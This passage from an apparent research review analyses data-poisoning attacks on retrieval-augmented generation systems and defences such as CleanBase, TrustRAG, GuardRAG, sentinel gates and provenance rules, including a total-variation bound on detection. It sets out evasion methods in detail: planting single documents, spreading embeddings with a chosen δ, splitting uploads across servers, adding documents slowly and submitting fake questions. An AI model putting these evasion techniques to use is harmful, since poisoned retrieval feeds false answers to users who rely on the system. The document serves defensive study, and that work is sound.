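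On HotpotQA, CleanBase may have helped the attacker slightly. It missed every planted document but deleted 4% of the clean ones, or about 200,000 passages, some of which would have competed for places in the top five. The planted share of the retrieved documents rose from 87.4% to 88.6%.

The retriever and CleanBase used the same encoder in these tests, so the attacker's two goals conflicted directly. Moving documents towards the question also moved them towards each other. Using a different encoder for the scan would weaken this conflict, which could make evasion easier for an attacker who knew both encoders. If the attacker didn't know the scanner's encoder, documents that were far apart in the retriever's space might still be close together in the scanner's. Jin and colleagues didn't test either case.

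### Planting fewer documents

CleanBase and GuardRAG act only on groups of three or more documents, so two planted documents escape both unless a clean document is close enough to form a group with them.

Jin and colleagues varied the number of planted documents from one to five on FiQA. With one or two, CleanBase did not reduce the attack's success. Without a defence, black-box PoisonedRAG succeeded 42% of the time with five documents and 29% with two, although the size of this drop is uncertain with 100 questions. In the main experiments, the attack with five documents succeeded only 13% of the time against CleanBase, so an attacker who expected CleanBase would do better with two.

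TrustRAG has no minimum of three and usually detects a pair, so the attacker has to plant a single document, which its clustering almost never catches. The next table shows what this costs. It averages Zhou and colleagues' results for PoisonedRAG over NQ, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO:

| Answering model | Planted documents | No defence | Clustering only | Full TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 98% | 6% | 4% |
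| | 1 | 75% | 48% | 13% |
| Mistral Nemo | 5 | 93% | 6% | 3% |
| | 1 | 54% | 46% | 12% |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 79% | 5% | 2% |
| | 1 | 37% | 35% | 6% |

Without a defence, planting one document instead of five reduced the attack's success rate by about a quarter of its original value with Llama and by more than half with GPT-4o. The drop may therefore be larger when the answering model is more capable. Part of the drop occurred because these documents didn't contain the question, so the retriever sometimes missed them. On NQ, it returned a lone planted document only about half the time. On HotpotQA, it returned the document every time, but success with GPT-4o still fell from 92% to 48%, so losing the support of the other planted documents also reduces success.

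Against clustering alone, attacks with one poisoned document succeeded seven to eight times as often as attacks with five. One document also did better than five against full TrustRAG, but it succeeded at most 13% of the time on average. Nearly all of TrustRAG's protection against a single document comes from its language-model check.

Full TrustRAG also made two other single-document attacks much less successful. Adversarial decoding searches for readable text that both ranks well and misleads the model. Averaged over the same three models and benchmarks, it succeeded 44% of the time without a defence, 47% with clustering alone and 8% with full TrustRAG. Zhou and colleagues also tested a "jamming" attack, which tries to make the model refuse to answer. It succeeded on 20–23% of NQ questions without a defence and on at most 2% with full TrustRAG.

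These tests usually used a document that could have belonged to a group, whereas CorruptRAG's document is designed to work alone. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* reports that both versions of CorruptRAG outperform existing attacks on several datasets. If that result holds widely, planting only one document reduces an attack's success less than PoisonedRAG's results suggest, because PoisonedRAG's documents weren't designed to work alone.

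Zhang and colleagues say that one version of CorruptRAG aims to make each planted document more effective by itself. If a test planted several of these documents per question, clustering could delete them as a group, so the test wouldn't measure how well a defence handles a single planted document.

Dahal and Xiong independently tested TrustRAG against lone poisoned documents on HotpotQA and found that it reduced the replies endorsing the false answer from 35 in 100 to 11. Zhou and colleagues' figures for a single planted document are similar.

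### Is the price high enough?

Evading detection usually makes the attack harder or less effective, as the defenders argue, but not by enough to make clustering a sufficient defence. Rewording takes little effort and needs no access to the retriever, yet it more than doubled the attack's success against CleanBase. Choosing documents with feedback from GuardRAG did not measurably reduce the attack's success on an undefended system. Planting a single document reduces the attack's success the most, particularly with GPT-4o, but it also makes clustering nearly irrelevant.

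A lower success rate may not deter an attacker. Someone who wants to spread a false claim about a product can target 20 questions about it instead of 10, and the extra documents take almost no effort to write. The lower rate matters more to an attacker who needs one particular answer to be wrong, or who can edit only a few pages.

The most effective attack on CleanBase required the attacker to know its encoder, and the one on GuardRAG required feedback from the defence. Keeping the encoder and settings private should make both somewhat harder, though an attacker could build a copy of the defence from published code and guess the rest. A minimum group size of two would make pairs of poisoned documents detectable, but it would also flag more clean documents.

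One weakness of the evidence is that most of the tests used only about 100 questions per benchmark. With that sample size, GuardRAG's 23% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 16% to 32%. The increase from 6% is therefore very unlikely to be chance, but small differences, such as the one between 38.7% and 37.3% for CleanBase, could easily be.

The other weakness is that developers designed most of the adaptive attacks on their own defences. They know where their defence is vulnerable, but they have less reason than a real attacker to keep improving an attack that has failed. In GuardRAG's test with two groups, for example, a persistent attacker would have noticed that the groups were merging and moved them further apart. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that CleanBase may be vulnerable to stronger adaptive attacks. The measured success rates are therefore better read as a minimum for what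 a capable attacker could achieve.

Kumar and Sahaym's independent test supports this reading. They lengthened planted medical passages, and most of them got past their version of TrustRAG's clustering. The added words barely affected retrieval, and adding them required no knowledge of TrustRAG's thresholds.

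## Mathematical limits on recognising a malicious group

Pathak and Sharma argue that no check made at upload can reliably catch the attacks that get past CleanBase or TrustRAG, because a coordinated attack and an honest batch of documents on one subject can have the same pattern of embeddings. They support this with a short proof and a set of experiments. The proof holds for any two kinds of batch, so whether it matters for real systems depends on the experiments.

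### An attack built to pass the checks

Pathak and Sharma attack a gate they had proposed in *When Global Gating Is Enough*. The gate stores several thousand reference questions, called sentinels, and rejects any new document that would rank in the top ten for too large a share of them. This works well against hubs, which are documents retrieved for many unrelated questions.

A document aimed at one question is harder to stop. When Pathak and Sharma gave a planted document the same embedding as its target question, it passed the gate for 50.6% of 10,200 questions. For the others, shifting the embedding slightly away from the average direction of all questions got the document past the gate, and typically left it with a cosine similarity of 0.986 to its target.

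The coordinated attack places ten vectors around such a point. Each vector is the base direction plus a random sideways step of length δ, scaled back to length 1. With 1,024 dimensions, random steps are almost at right angles to each other, so two planted documents have a cosine similarity of about

1 / (1 + δ²)

This is the earlier formula c² + (1 − c²)r with r = 0, which means the documents have nothing in common except their closeness to the question. A step of 0.1 gives a similarity of 0.99. A step of 0.55 gives 0.77, about what Jiao and colleagues measured between clean documents retrieved for one question. In a collection of 100,000 financial, medical and scientific texts, ten tightly grouped vectors passed the gate and took almost all of the top ten places.

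Real attackers have to write text. Pathak and Sharma also wrote ten fluent documents for each target, combining the question's terms with a made-up claim. All ten passed the gate and filled the top ten results, and Qwen2.5-7B repeated the claim for 88% of the targets. But ten documents with the same claim and similar wording probably have an r well above zero. The gate examines documents one at a time, and Pathak and Sharma don't report that the ten would also pass a check for groups of similar documents. The 88% therefore doesn't measure the success rate of the spread-out attack in the experiments below.

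### Total variation distance and the bound

Suppose an operator sorts uploaded batches by how similar their documents are, with these invented frequencies:

| Kind of batch | Share of attacks | Share of legitimate batches |
|---|---|---|
| Tight | 20% | 10% |
| Moderate | 50% | 40% |
| Loose | 30% | 50% |

The total variation distance measures how far apart the two columns are. If A(w) and B(w) are the probabilities of batch w among attacks and legitimate uploads, then

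TV(A, B) = ½ Σ |A(w) − B(w)|

Here it is ½ (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2) = 0.2. It is 0 when the columns are identical and 1 when no kind of batch occurs in both. Pathak and Sharma's bound is

detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ TV(A, B)

where the detection rate is the share of attacks that a check flags and the false-alarm rate is the share of legitimate batches that it flags.

To prove it, let f(w) be the probability that the check flags batch w. The left-hand side is then the sum of f(w) × [A(w) − B(w)] over all batches. This sum is largest if the check flags every kind of batch that is more common among attacks than among legitimate batches, and no other kind. In the example, the check would flag tight and moderate batches, which make up 70% of attacks and 50% of legitimate batches, a difference of 20 percentage points. Because each column adds up to 100%, the positive and negative differences between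 the columns cancel out. The positive differences therefore add up to half the sum of the absolute differences, and that half is the total variation distance.

The function f can describe any rule, so more training data or a better algorithm can't beat the bound. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, applies the same mathematics to the detection of AI-written text. If attacks and legitimate batches are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is (1 − TV)/2, or 40% in the example. Schnell points out that this limit depends on the evidence available to the detector.

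At low false-alarm rates, even the best check may have a detection rate far below the bound. In the example, the bound allows a detection rate of 21% at a false-alarm rate of 1%, but the best check reaches only 2%, by flagging one in ten tight batches.

An attacker can choose δ to make the total variation distance as small as possible. No check can flag attacks more often than it flags legitimate batches if the distance reaches 0, but the bound permits almost perfect detection if the distance stays near 1. Only measurements can show how small an attacker can make it.

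### Checks on whole batches

Pathak and Sharma built two checks that examine a batch as a group. The similarity check measures how close each document is to its nearest neighbours in the batch. When they set it to flag 1% of legitimate single-topic batches, it caught all attacks with a δ of up to 0.3, where planted documents have a similarity of at least 0.92. It missed attacks with a δ between about 0.4 and 0.7.

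The shared-sentinel check counts how often documents in a batch would enter the top ten for the same sentinels. Spread-out documents still serve one target, so they tend to share the sentinels near it. Pathak and Sharma combined this check with the gate and a stricter similarity check:

| δ | Approximate similarity between planted documents | Top-ten places won by documents that passed every check |
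|---|---|---|
| 0.05–0.40 | 0.86 or more | 0 |
| 0.55 | 0.77 | 4.1 |
| 0.70 | 0.67 | 4.6 |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 3.1 |

Over five runs, an attacker who chose the best δ kept an average of 4.5 of the top ten places, which could easily be enough to mislead the model. Accepting false alarms on up to 10% of legitimate batches didn't reduce this average. It fell to zero only when the shared-sentinel check flagged every batch in which two documents shared a sentinel, and that included every legitimate batch.

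The figure of 4.5 depends heavily on the set-up. It rose to 7.8 on a collection of general web and encyclopedia texts. When Pathak and Sharma rebuilt the test for five encoders, it ranged from 7.6 to 9.3, with 8.8 for BGE-large, the encoder in the original test. Cutting the number of sentinels from 5,570 to 1,114 roughly doubled the attacker's share. The attack still worked in every version, but an operator can't rely on any particular number of places staying clean.

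An attacker may also be able to keep the documents out of the same batch. If a large collection is spread over several servers, each server checks only its own uploads, and the attacker sends one document to each, no server receives a group to detect.

### Legitimate batches at the same location

Because two handmade checks can't represent every possible check, Pathak and Sharma trained a classifier on thousands of attacks and legitimate batches, using the similarities within each batch, the shape of the group and its position relative to the sentinels. They report its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen legitimate batch. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

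The classifier distinguished attacks from real batches in the collection with an AUC of 1.00, including unusually tight batches and batches on subjects that few sentinels cover. It used location to tell them apart. To pass the gate, an attack has to lie in a direction with few sentinels nearby, and the existing documents mostly lie elsewhere.

However, honest documents on a new subject could also lie in such a direction. To simulate this, Pathak and Sharma moved the embeddings of real batches to directions that the gate would accept, and the AUC fell to 0.46. When the legitimate batches included the moved ones and the false-alarm rate was 1%, the classifier caught 4.2% of attacks and flagged 3.8% of the moved batches.

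This result comes partly from how they built the comparison. They note that an attacker can rotate the embeddings of a real batch onto the target question without changing any similarities within the batch. If the attack and the legitimate batch are both real groups moved to sparsely covered directions, a classifier has little left to tell them apart. The attacks in the comparison were probably of this kind, because random steps spread a group almost equally in all directions, whereas a real topic varies more in some directions than in others.

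Moved embeddings also may not correspond to any text a person would write. Pathak and Sharma partly address this concern, reporting that the classifier did no better when they turned the attack into real, though garbled, text.

The classifier's success and its failure don't carry equal weight as evidence. Tao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance*, explain that, with equal numbers of both kinds, any classifier gives a lower limit on the distance:

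TV ≥ 1 − 2 × error rate

A classifier that makes almost no errors therefore shows that the distance is close to 1. If a classifier performs at chance, a better one might still find a difference. So the experiments establish that attacks differ from the real batches in the collection, but only suggest that they don't differ from the moved batches.

### How common are such uploads?

The practical force of the argument depends on how many legitimate uploads resemble the moved batches. Suppose a share w of legitimate batches look exactly like attacks, and the classifier can separate all the others perfectly. The total variation distance is then 1 − w. An operator who accepts a false-alarm rate of 1% can flag look-alike batches at random until they make up 1% of all legitimate batches, which gives

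detection rate = 1% / w

up to a maximum of 100%.

| Share of legitimate batches that look like attacks (w) | Best detection rate at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|
| 1% | 100% |
| 5% | 20% |
| 25% | 4% |
| 100% | 1% |

Pathak and Sharma's figures imply that w, the share of legitimate batches that were moved, was at most 26%, because the classifier flagged 3.8% of the moved batches but only 1% of all legitimate ones. In a collection where w was 1%, the same kind of classifier could catch nearly every attack at the same false-alarm rate.

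Pathak and Sharma don't estimate w from real uploads. In *RARE*, Cho and Lee (2026) provide some indirect evidence by measuring the share of facts in a collection that appear in more than one passage. The share was 1.4% for Wikipedia, 25.1% for US federal law, 49.7% for patents and 63.2% for companies' annual financial reports. Groups of similar honest documents are therefore common in business collections, but most may be about subjects that the sentinels already cover.

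Honest bulk uploads happen. In 2014, one bot was adding about 10,000 short articles a day, mostly on species and places, to Wikipedias in Swedish and two Philippine languages. A company launching a product may upload a manual, a price list and several notices before any customer has asked about it, so sentinels drawn from past questions would cover it poorly. w could well be above 1% for a collection that often takes in new subjects, but it could be lower for a mature one with broad coverage.

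A low overall false-alarm rate can also hide a serious problem. Even if w is 1%, a check that catches every attack also flags every honest batch that looks like an attack. These batches cover new subjects, and users may need them most because the collection has nothing else on those subjects.

### Watching which questions retrieve a group

Pathak and Sharma propose waiting until people ask questions before checking for an attack. Their detector looks for a question whose top ten results contain many recently added documents, then counts how many other questions retrieve the same documents. If a legitimate batch covers a subject that interests people, various questions should retrieve it. Documents from a coordinated attack should appear in the results for the targeted question and almost no others.

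The detector was tested on attacks against 300 questions and on 300 legitimate batches of new documents. It caught every attack at a false-alarm rate of 1%. It also raised no alarm for the 714 ordinary questions that retrieved the legitimate new documents.

The test favoured the detector because people were already asking about the honest uploads. Even so, the 300 batches averaged only 2.4 questions each (714 in total), so the detector may have been separating groups that served one question from groups that served two or three.

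In real use, many honest documents are rarely retrieved. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RAGPulse*, analysed a week of requests to a university's question-answering system and found that it retrieved a few passages very often and the vast majority much less often. *ContextPilot* (2025) reports that the most popular 20% of documents accounted for 49.6% to 79.2% of retrievals in three datasets. A new document on an obscure regulation might be retrieved for only one question in a month and look just like a poisoned document.

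The detector also needs time to collect evidence. When someone first asks about a new subject, an honest batch has been retrieved for only one question, just like a malicious one. If the operator withholds the documents then, the system can't answer the first questions on any new subject, but waiting means that the first people to ask a targeted question receive the false answer. *Semantic Chameleon* describes a similar signal, a sudden rise in retrievals of a previously dormant document, but doesn't test it because that would require data from long-term use.

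Pathak and Sharma acknowledge four ways to evade their detector:

- The attacker can target a popular question and accept fewer of the top ten places.
- The attacker can spread the planted documents over several popular questions.
- The attacker can add the documents slowly, so that they no longer count as recent.
- The attacker can submit fake questions to create the appearance of demand.

They tested none of these. Waiting is easy for a patient attacker, and anyone can submit fake questions to a public chatbot. The 100% detection rate therefore applies only to attackers who don't know about the detector.

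### Which clustering defences the bound covers

The bound formally covers checks that use only the embeddings of documents uploaded together and the sentinels. These include the gate, the two batch checks, and K-means or any other clustering method applied to an upload.

CleanBase is just outside this definition because it compares documents across the whole stored collection. But the same proof works if A and B describe whole collections instead of batches, one with an attack and the other with an honest group in its place. CleanBase uses no questions, so a limit of this kind applies to it too, though nobody has measured the relevant distance. The error bounds that Jin and colleagues prove for CleanBase don't contradict this limit, because the bounds depend on how often pairs of planted documents exceed the similarity threshold, and an attacker can make that happen less often.

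TrustRAG, GuardRAG, RAGDefender and CoordGuard act after retrieval, so Pathak and Sharma's experiments don't apply to them. However, their clustering steps keep no record of what other questions retrieve, so they lack the signal that the demand detector uses. A version of the bound still applies to them, in which B describes retrieved sets without an attack. Clean paraphrases of one fact can form a group as tight as a planted one, so the distance is probably well below 1 for some questions. The distance may still be larger than at upload, and the good detection rates against ordinary PoisonedRAG show that it is large for that attack.

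The bound also does not cover checks that read the text, even when they run at upload. Such a check could use a language model to look for new documents that contradict established ones. Pathak and Sharma's broader statement that every filter at upload fails therefore goes further than their proof. A simpler text check, which filtered for unnatural wording, flagged all of the garbled planted documents but none of the fluent ones.

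In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) tested a four-stage content filter on an AI agent's stored memories. The filter caught 83% of hidden instructions but none of 360 plainly worded false statements, three for each of 120 questions. Karunanidhi argues that a filter generally can't identify a false statement from its text alone, so it needs outside information.

### What provenance would add

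Provenance means where a document came from, including who uploaded it and through which channel. Two batches with identical embeddings can still differ in provenance. Suppose 90% of attacks and 20% of legitimate batches come from new accounts. Flagging every batch from a new account then catches 90% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 20%, so the total variation distance between attacks and legitimate batches is at least 0.7, even if their embeddings have the same distribution. An attacker can reduce this distance by using older accounts.

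Linking uploads from the same source also helps detection. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) argues that even a small difference between two distributions becomes easier to detect with more samples. In the earlier example with tight, moderate and loose batches, the distance rises from 0.20 for one batch to 0.26 for two independent batches from the same source. Extra batches don't help if the two distributions are identical. An attacker can also make batches harder to link by using a different account for each one.

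*When Global Gating Is Enough* notes that a provenance rule that rejects every document from an untrusted source achieves a 1% false-alarm rate only if at least 99% of clean sources are already trusted. An operator could instead apply the rule only to groups that clustering has flagged. If clustering flags 5% of clean documents and 80% of those come from trusted sources, deleting the rest loses only 1% of all clean documents. This would allow a looser similarity threshold, which could catch attacks whose documents are more spread out. Pathak and Sharma recommend using provenance alongside their gate but haven't tested a combined rule.

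Karunanidhi tested a softer approach that lowers the retrieval scores of memories from untrusted channels. Without this penalty, the false statements reduced the agent's accuracy from 85% to 30%. The system's default penalty made no measurable difference. A larger penalty worked when the correct evidence came from trusted channels, but when it came from untrusted ones, the retriever returned none of it and accuracy fell to 4%. Karunanidhi suggests limiting how many retrieved memories can come from untrusted channels, but hasn't built this.

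Allowing only documents on an approved list is stricter still. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* tested such a list on UK building guidance and found no measurable loss of accuracy on ordinary questions. The filter doesn't judge content, so it removes genuine new amendments along with forged ones. Text from an unlisted amendment could still reach the model through that system's separate index of entities and relationships, as planted text did.

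A trusted source can also contain text written by an attacker. If the operator trusts all of Wikipedia, a malicious edit gets the same label as the rest of the article, so the operator would also need to check the edit history.
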